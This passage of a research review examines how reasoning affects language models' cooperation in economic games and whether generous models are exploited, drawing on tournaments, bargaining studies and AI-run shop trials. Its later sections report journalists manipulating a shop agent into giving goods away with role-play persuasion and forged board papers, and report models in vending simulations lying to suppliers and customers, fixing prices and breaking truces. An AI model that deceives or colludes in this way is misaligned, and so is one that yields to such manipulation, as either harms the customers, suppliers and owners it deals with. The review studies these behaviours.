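| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 50%, 10% | 100%, 0% | 64%, 0% |

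The dictator game results are less dramatic than the others. People give about 28% on average, and reasoning moved giving closer to that level in four of the five model families. Only Qwen3 ended far below it.

The models again differ in how much their giving varied around the average. o1 gave nothing in 16% of trials and seems to have given exactly half in the other 84%, since that would produce the published average of 42% and standard deviation of 18.3 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 gave close to 28% almost every time, but it gave almost nothing in a study by Polachek and colleagues, whose prompt pointed out that the lowest offer would leave it with the most money.

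The order of the options may have exaggerated some of the drops. In the games with two options, Option A was always the cooperative choice or, in the punishment games, the punishing one. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in at least 96 of 100 trials in all four of these games. A habit of picking the first option would produce the same result. GPT-4o shows no such habit, since it chose Option A only 13 times in one of the punishment games. The dictator game has no labeled options, so Gemini's drop from 47% to 30% there is better evidence than its drop from 100% to 2% in the public goods game.

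Results from the punishment games are evidence against explaining the fall in cooperation by self-interest alone. In one game, the model sees player B take 30 points from player C, and can give up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from B. A player who cared only about its own points in that round would never do this. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59, but DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, did so every time. When the partner had instead failed to return the model's own gift, reasoning lowered punishment in all five model families.

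### Separate models and thinking switches

o1 and GPT-4o are different models, as are the paired Gemini and DeepSeek models. Li and Shirado assume that the two models in each pair share much of their training, but other differences could contribute to the gaps. The Claude and Qwen3 results don't have this problem, because each pair is one model with its thinking mode switched off or on. As *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) explains, the two modes of such a model share all their parameters and differ only in the prompt template.

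Turning on built-in reasoning without changing the weights took Qwen3 from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating. The same change lowered Claude's cooperation rate only from 100% to 96%.

The difference between Claude and Qwen3 may partly reflect how much each model thinks. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that the average number of reasoning tokens varied about 100-fold across several providers' lightest thinking settings. Switching thinking off may not remove all reasoning, since a model can still work through the problem in its answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) therefore tests the built-in switch separately from an instruction to think step by step. Li and Shirado let the models answer in plain text, so some "non-reasoning" answers may have included a calculation, which would make the measured gap too small.

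Comparing a model with thinking on and off also can't show how reasoning training changed the weights, because the model has gone through that training in both cases. Measuring this would require checkpoints from before and after the reasoning stage, both answering without a thinking trace.

### Mixed groups over ten rounds

Keeping points might be the better decision for a player. To test whether it earns a player more over time, Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game, using every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. They ran each mix 100 times.

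Groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points in total, and groups of four o1 players averaged 740. Earnings fell with each o1 player added. These totals appear to exclude the points players received at the start of each round, because four players who never contributed would still have 4,000 points after ten rounds. With those points included, the totals would be about 7,932 and 4,740. The o1 groups gained 81% less from cooperation but finished with about 40% fewer points.

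Li told Petrova that the selfish behavior of reasoning models was contagious and lowered the collective performance of cooperative models by 81%. But that figure matches the gap between all-o1 groups and all-GPT-4o groups, and neither kind of group mixed selfish and cooperative models.

GPT-4o and o1 influenced each other somewhat in mixed groups. GPT-4o contributed less over time, especially in groups with more o1 players, while o1 contributed slightly more when it played with GPT-4o. In groups with two players of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. A player who keeps its points ends any one round 100 points ahead of a player who contributes, and o1 earned more than GPT-4o within mixed groups, at least in the early rounds. But o1 would have earned even more in a group where everyone contributed.

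### Thinking and generosity in later tests

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, January 2026) also uses the dictator game to compare models with and without thinking. The models divided sums of $5 to $15 in whole dollars, sometimes after the researchers had induced sadness through the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. Sadness tends to increase giving in people, and it did so in the thinking models under both methods. The effects in non-thinking models were weaker and less consistent. The researchers report how much sadness changed giving, but not how much each mode gave in a neutral state, so the experiment doesn't show whether thinking makes a model less generous.

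Tak and colleagues' other tasks are more informative about why thinking might reduce cooperation. When choosing between a sure amount and a gamble, non-thinking models often barely responded to which option was worth more on average. With thinking enabled, Qwen3-4B switched sharply to the gamble once its expected value exceeded the sure amount. Tak and colleagues conclude that thinking models maximize expected gains when the prompt gives no explicit instructions. Yet when asked to price everyday objects, Qwen3-4B with thinking enabled would sell them for $5.17 on average and buy them for up to $7.89. A trader seeking profit would set the selling price above the buying price, so thinking does not make the model pursue personal gain in every choice.

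Several other experiments found reasoning models cooperating. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had three older non-reasoning models and three newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The newer models' behavior in the last round ranged from sustained cooperation to systematic defection, although a player who cares only about points should always defect there.

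The models also played a harmony game, where self-interest favors cooperating. The reasoning models cooperated almost every time, unlike the older models. This increase is hard to explain if reasoning simply makes models less kind or more suspicious. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups also differ in training data, size and preference training, so reasoning may not be responsible for the whole change.

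More reasoning can also mean larger contributions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game in which players could pay to reward or punish each other. The prompts stated no goal. Non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, while o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. This fits the pattern Li and Shirado found, but o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

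The o3-mini groups earned less despite their extra contributions. Average payoffs fell from 43.7 tokens per round at low effort to 37.0 at high effort, below the 40 that players would earn if nobody contributed or sanctioned anyone. Contributions alone would have given the high-effort groups about 47.5 tokens, but they lost the difference through sanctions. Punishment became more common relative to reward as effort increased, and each token spent on punishment removes three from the target.

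Reasoning may also make a model more responsive to evidence that cooperation will be mutual. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a score for how similar their partner was. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, most models switched to full cooperation at a threshold between 60% and 80%, but GPT-4o mixed its choices at every level of similarity. Higher reasoning effort brought behavior closer to the researchers' formal model. In the $2-for-$5 game, a player whose partner makes the same choice with probability q can expect 5q − 2 dollars from paying and 5(1 − q) from not paying. If the player treats its own choice as a sign of the partner's, paying is better when q is above 0.7.

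Answers without reasoning can also be an unstable baseline. When Liu and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their memory experiments, Llama 4 Scout's cooperation in one of the games was 1% with two visible rounds, 99% with three and 0% with five. With eighty visible rounds, it averaged 67% across three runs, and the spread was so large that two runs must have been close to 100% and one close to zero. A single comparison of answers with and without reasoning could therefore suggest a large effect in either direction.

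### What a group goal would change

Reasoning may lower cooperation because it helps a model calculate payoffs. The harmony game supports this, as does *CoopEval*, in which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models selfish goals. Recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, but often cooperated once they could sign contracts or delegate to a mediator. A contract can make cooperation profitable even for a selfish player. In the $2-for-$5 game, suppose a contract says that anyone who doesn't pay owes $3 to a partner who does. Paying then earns $3 instead of $2 if the partner pays, and $1 instead of nothing if the partner doesn't.

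However, a model's choice depends on its goal as well as its calculations. In the game that GPT-4o played, contributing lowers the contributor's score by 50 points and raises the group's total by 100. GPT-4o chose to maximize self-interest without being told to. If the prompt asked for the highest group total, contributing would be the best choice whatever the others did, and on this explanation, reasoning should then raise cooperation.

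Another explanation is that reasoning changes how a model reads the task. The model may come to treat the prompt as a contest or a game theory exercise, where the textbook answer is to keep the points. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive bias from programs built to beat people at zero-sum games such as poker. This is speculative, but if reasoning does make models read the task competitively, it could still lower cooperation when the prompt states a group goal. Describing the same payoffs as a joint project among colleagues should then reduce the effect.

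*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) offers some evidence that models can misread a group task. The agents had a cooperative objective and could help each other without giving anything up. Some models still withheld help or bargained over it, and in their private reasoning, across 8,807 recorded thoughts, they described this as a deliberate strategy. The researchers caution that such reasoning may be a rationalization of a choice rather than its cause. Reasoning doesn't always lead to bargaining. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, planned to fulfill the other agents' requests first to build goodwill.

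Another possible cause is training that rewards models for solving problems with a single correct answer. A model trained this way may look for one correct answer in every prompt, and for a self-interested player in a one-shot public goods game that answer is to contribute nothing. With a group goal, the correct answer would be to contribute, so the model should do so almost every time. Better calculation would lead to similar behavior, but if the training changed the model's habits, the effect should also appear when thinking is switched off.

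The evidence for such a change is mixed. GPT-4o became less cooperative when it reasoned even though its weights stayed the same, so this kind of training isn't necessary for the effect. In *CoopShift*, DeepSeekMath's contributions collapsed after mathematics training, but such training barely changed cooperation in the Nemotron lineage. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning enabled, which is consistent with training having changed their default behavior. But the selfish goals in the prompts could also have produced this result.

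## Whether generous models are exploited

A generous model can do well as long as its partners are fair. In most experiments on giving and cooperation, chat models played against copies of themselves or divided money with a recipient who could not respond, so they rarely met anyone trying to exploit them. In tests with hostile opponents, hard bargainers and scheming customers, several chat models lost money that a more careful player would have kept. Generosity was seldom the only possible reason for these losses, and some newer models have exploited others instead.

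### Measuring exploitation

Suppose two players play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both earn 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The table shows what three simple strategies earn against two kinds of partner. A fair partner starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, while a taker always defects.

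| Strategy | Points against the fair partner | Points against the taker | Taker's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Copy the partner's last move | 30 | 9 | 14 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 10 |

A model that always cooperates earns as much against the fair partner as one that copies its partner, so their earnings differ only against a taker. The copying model's total drops from 30 points with the fair partner to 9 with the taker. Most of this drop is unavoidable, because no strategy can earn more than 10 points against a player who always defects. The loss from exploitation is the gap between what a model earned and the most it could have earned against the same partner. By this measure, always cooperating loses 10 points against the taker and copying loses 1.

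Always defecting loses nothing to the taker, but it earns 16 fewer points than always cooperating against the fair partner. If these two strategies were the only options, always cooperating would earn more on average unless more than about 62% of partners were takers. Making a model harder to exploit can therefore lose it more points than being exploited would.

### Different reasons for the same loss

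Suppose a model runs a shop and sells a drink for $2 after buying it for $3. If the model is generous, it would offer the low price even to customers who don't ask for a discount. If it naively believed a customer's promise to pay the difference later, a few broken promises should make it stop. If it refused three times and gave in to the fourth request, that suggests it yields to pressure.

The model may also just be bad at business. If it never looked up what the drink cost, showing it the cost should solve the problem. A poor bargainer also makes mistakes that help nobody, such as turning down a profitable sale. In the ultimatum games of Araujo and Uhlig, some models lost money by offering far too much and others by offering so little that the responder refused.

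### Tournaments with hostile players

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered chat models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the example above. Most tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of two models and ten fixed strategies. Some fixed strategies were forgiving, some never forgave a defection, and one opened by defecting to test its opponent. After each phase, strategies with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost them. The researchers asked the models to maximize their total score and told them the chance that the match would end after each round.

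The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three of the tournaments.

| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini's cooperation | Gemini's cooperation | GPT-4o mini's final copies | Gemini's final copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 85% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 87% | 77% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 96% | 2% | 0 | 16 |

GPT-4o mini benefited from cooperating when matches were long. If each round has a probability p of being the last, a match lasts 1/p rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until the first betrayal and defects from then on, for example, always cooperating earns an average of 3/p points. Always defecting earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 5 + (1/p − 1). Cooperating therefore earns more if p is below 50%. With p at 10%, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14, but with p at 75%, cooperating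 earns 4 and defecting earns 5.3.

At 75%, GPT-4o mini should therefore have defected even against the partner most likely to punish it. Instead, it cooperated more than before and was eliminated from the tournament after two phases. Naive trust could explain this, but matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so the model had little chance to learn whom it was facing. It may also have failed to work out that short matches favor defection, or cooperated out of habit.

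Elimination also makes the loss look larger than it may have been. The tournament squares each strategy's score relative to the average before assigning copies, which magnifies small differences. Payne and Alloui-Cros report average scores only 2% apart, at 2.21 points per move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. These averages probably understate the gap, however, because GPT-4o mini played only in the early phases, when some partners still cooperated, while Gemini later played mostly against copies of itself, which also defected.

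A forgiving model can also do well. Another tournament started with four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a random player and a program that estimates its opponent's strategy. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. Claude and GPT-4o mini both cooperated in 96% of their moves. Claude was the most willing to resume cooperating after a betrayal, yet it grew to five copies while GPT-4o mini shrank to three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of two copies could be due to chance.

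### Concessions in a trading game

Most real bargaining involves goods that the two sides value differently, so a concession by one side can raise the total value. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a game in which three players trade colored chips. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1 for each of the other colors, and earns the increase in the value of their chips. The researchers paid 216 people to play, then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, or a Bayesian program they had written for the game. The program estimates the other players' values from their decisions and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

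In the three-color version, people achieved 59% of the maximum total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across all versions, the Bayesian program achieved 74% to 80%, while Gemini achieved 42% to 45%.

GPT-4o matched people's total but traded differently. People usually proposed to swap equal numbers of chips, and most of their proposals would have earned them something. Both language models tended to propose trades that gained them little, and they proposed trades at a loss more often than people did, sometimes offering five chips for one. The other models in the group readily accepted. The Bayesian program asked for more chips than it gave, and other copies of the program often refused.

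The total gain can't show whether a player is being exploited. Suppose one player values red chips at $0.40 and another values them at $0.60, while both value green chips at $0.50. If the first offers five red chips for one green chip and the second accepts, the first loses $1.50 and the second gains $2.50, so the total rises by $1. If every model in a group makes such offers, each recovers some of its losses when the others concede to it. A selfish player in that group could accept the concessions and make none. Qian and colleagues warn of this risk but didn't test it, because they never mixed different kinds of players in a group.

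The concessions may come from instruction tuning on cooperative dialogues, from caution, or from a learned dislike of unequal outcomes, but the experiment can't show which. The losses from conceding also came partly from poor planning, because GPT-4o often gave away chips early that it needed for a better trade later. Having the models draft several proposals and choose among them barely helped.

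### Agreeable and poorly planned bargaining

In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, an early experiment, Noh and Chang (2024) found that agreeable agents got less money on average than disagreeable ones when the two reached a deal. The agents were copies of GPT-4 Turbo prompted to have different personalities. Each pair had six rounds to agree on how to divide $100, and both got nothing if they failed. In the deals they reached, the disagreeable agent got $67 on average if it made the first offer and $59 if it made the second.

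But the agreeable agents earned more over the whole experiment, because the disagreeable ones often failed to reach any deal. A disagreeable agent that averages $63 per deal has to reach one at least 79% of the time to beat an agent that always gets $50. Across all personalities, only 64% of these games ended in agreement. The disagreeable agents also lost most of their advantage when the players divided apples, bananas and crepes that they valued differently, because both sides could gain by trading what they wanted less. Since the personalities came from prompts, the experiment shows what an agreeable model can lose but not whether training makes models agreeable.

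A more recent experiment points to a lack of strategy. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the reasoning model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, color and warranty. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of what the other wanted. A good negotiator could use that list to concede a term that matters greatly to the other side and demand something valuable in return.

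There is no sign that having the list helped the sellers. Cosentino and colleagues scored each deal from 0, the point at which an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's decline is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance. In their reasoning, the sellers often identified the buyer's priorities correctly, but they then moved their offers towards those priorities without getting much in return. For example, when a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was almost the same as when the buyer gave way.

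As a buyer, however, the same model tended to withhold what it believed the seller wanted, so a general tendency to please can't explain the results. Qwen may have learned from its training text that sellers accommodate customers, or post-training may have taught it to serve whoever is in the customer's position. A prompt requiring both sides to name something in return for every concession didn't make deals more efficient, and more negotiations between informed agents failed.

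Final prices followed the opening price much more closely than they followed the agents' preferences. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect when Gemini 1.5 Pro bargained for a camera. The model paid $445 on average when the seller opened at $550, and $432 when the seller opened at $520. The paper also describes a buyer that offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and then returned to $480. Neither generosity nor shrewd bargaining explains this sequence, since the buyer lowered its offers and then went back to its highest one without getting anything for it. Fine-tuning on negotiations that people preferred reportedly improved the models' bargaining, so training after the base stage can reduce such losses as well as cause them.

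### Claude as a shopkeeper

*Project Vend* describes Anthropic's test of whether a model could run a real shop. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through the messaging service Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, and some tried to take advantage of Claudius. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, but it lost money.

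Claudius may have made several of its mistakes because it yielded to pressure. Employees persuaded it to provide discount codes, and it let other customers use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost all of its customers received the 25% employee discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

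Other mistakes had nothing to do with kindness. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, which helped neither the shop nor the customer. The largest drop in the shop's value came from metal cubes that Claudius sold at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes had cost.

Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests, such as those for discounts, but blamed many of the mistakes on missing tools and instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but for different losses. Helpfulness could explain the discount codes, but not why Claudius ignored a customer who wanted to pay more than six times the going price.

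### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the shop mostly stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added customer records, better web search and an inventory showing what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering. Another copy of Claude, called Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive.

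Anthropic considers forcing Claudius to follow procedures one of its most effective changes. Claudius had to check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, which usually led it to quote higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery times. This suggests that many of the earlier losses came from quick, uninformed answers. However, Anthropic also changed the model, tools and instructions during the same period, and its employees grew tired of pressing for deals, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

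The chief executive, Seymour, helped less than one would think from the fall in discounts alone. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25% discount on a $4 item costs the shop $1, while a full refund costs it $4. Seymour rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, so they probably shared weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite Seymour.

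Even with the newer models, people could mislead the shop. Claudius and Seymour were ready to agree to a contract that fixed the price of onions for delivery months later, until an employee told them that US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also accepted an unsupported claim about how a group of employees had voted, and announced that one of them had become the company's chief executive. These mistakes look more like naive trust than generosity. But Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of the problems, because it made the models act more like a friend who wants to be nice than like a business.

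### The newsroom trial

In late 2025, the Wall Street Journal tried both versions of the shop in its newsroom. In Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, Sonnet 3.7 followed its rules strictly while only a few people could talk to it. Once nearly 70 journalists had access, they wore it down. One needed more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine, after which it made everything free for what was meant to be a day. Another told Claudius that it was breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, so it set all prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

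The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour, refused price cuts at first. A journalist then presented forged company papers, including a board decision to suspend all profit-making sales. Claudius passed the decision on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it, and everything became free again. After the earlier bargaining had tested whether Claudius would yield, the forgery tested whether it could recognize a false authority, so an obedient manager with no generosity might have made the same mistake.

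The shop earned acceptable margins from customers who dealt in good faith and lost money to people who tried to cheat it. This is like comparing a fair partner with a taker, though the offices, customers and periods also differed. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its goals because long conversations had filled its context window, the text it can take into account at once. The version in the shop also had fewer safeguards than the Claude models Anthropic offers to the public. There was no human shopkeeper for comparison, so we don't know how much of the loss an ordinary person would have avoided.

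### Ruthless shopkeepers

Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business in which several newer Claude models behaved very differently. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each run lasts a simulated year, includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and is scored by the final balance. Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.6 agreed on prices with competitors, lied to suppliers about exclusive deals and lied to customers about refunds.

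The prompt probably encouraged this. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that the model was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximize the balance, and that it worked out it was in a simulation. The office shop trial had a milder instruction, to generate profits, and its customers were real people who could complain. The difference between the two trials therefore doesn't show that newer models are less generous by default.

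Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models, and showed none of the deception seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It also earned less. Anthropic had found it somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where a model acts on its own, including against malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. A post on Backlist gives poor resistance to hostile agents as one reason for the lower earnings. Opus 4.8 may therefore have earned less partly because others deceived it more easily, and not only because it stopped deceiving them.

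Honesty doesn't have to reduce a model's profits. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5.5 outperformed Opus 4.7 while using clean tactics in a version of Vending-Bench with competing shops. Altman has an obvious interest in the result, but he was citing tests by Andon Labs. A model can refuse to lie to suppliers and still check their prices and reject bad offers.

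The next release, Claude Fable 5, again used deception. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival shop depend on it for supplies. In the company's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In a competition reported in July 2026, the models also took advantage of each other. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them all $1.50, and then charged $2.14. If three shops split 300 sales equally at $2.15, each makes a profit of $65. If one then cuts its price by a cent and every customer chooses the cheapest shop, it makes $192 and the other two make nothing. The shops that keep to the agreed price are like the player who always cooperates with a taker,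 although their customers benefit when the cartel breaks down.

Claude Opus 5 played in the same competition and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, against two for the GPT model and one for Kimi K3, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. In Project Vend, by contrast, refunds were one of the main ways Claude gave money away.

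### Whether training is the cause

None of these tournaments, bargaining experiments or shop trials compared a base model with a model trained from it. *CoopShift* made this comparison and found that post-trained checkpoints earned less than their base models in two games. The post-trained checkpoints lost points because they cooperated too little with copies of themselves, and no partner exploited their generosity.

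The hypothesis that helpfulness training makes models exploitable is reasonable but has not been tested directly. The best evidence for it is that Claudius kept returning to discounts after agreeing to stop, since a good assistant usually does what people ask. However, the same Qwen model conceded as a seller but withheld as a buyer. Later Claude models, which Anthropic also trained to be helpful, lied to suppliers and withheld refunds when instructed to put profit first. If helpfulness training leads to concessions, a model's role and instructions can outweigh that effect.

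A fairer test would use the SFT and preference-trained checkpoints of one lineage in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against two scripted opponents. One would defect without comment, and the other would make the same moves but apologize politely and ask for another chance. If preference training teaches a model to grant requests, the preference-trained checkpoint should lose more than the SFT checkpoint, but mainly against the opponent that asks. If it raises generosity or trust in general, the preference-trained checkpoint should lose more against both. The base model could also play against the silent opponent.

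### Whose money it is

Generosity is a fault only if the model gives away money against the owner's wishes. Nobody loses anything when a chat model gives a stranger half of an imaginary $100, but if a person asks a model to sell a car for the best price, every needless concession costs that person money. In Project Vend, Anthropic had told Claudius to make a profit, so giving items away was a mistake.

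People seem to expect a model to share when its owner has given no instruction. In the British survey by Niszczota and Antoniou, the equal split had the highest average rating whether a person divided £10 or a language model did it for them. But participants rated most divisions as less appropriate when the model made them. On a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), the model scored 0.21 lower when the recipient got £4, which was the largest gap, and 0.20 lower for the equal split. Nearly twice as many participants thought giving away all £10 was the most appropriate choice when the model decided as when a person did.

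Participants gave these ratings as observers, and none of the £10 was theirs, so the ratings don't show that the owner wants the model to be generous. A person might approve of equal splits in general and still be annoyed when their own assistant gives away half of their £10.

People also accept a model refusing a bad deal on its owner's behalf. In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. Overall, they rated rejections by a language model acting for someone about as appropriate as rejections by a person. They approved more of a person rejecting an offer when it came from a model rather than another person, but the difference was clear only for offers of more than half. A model that makes an unusually generous offer for its owner may therefore give up money without earning the goodwill a person would get for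 it.
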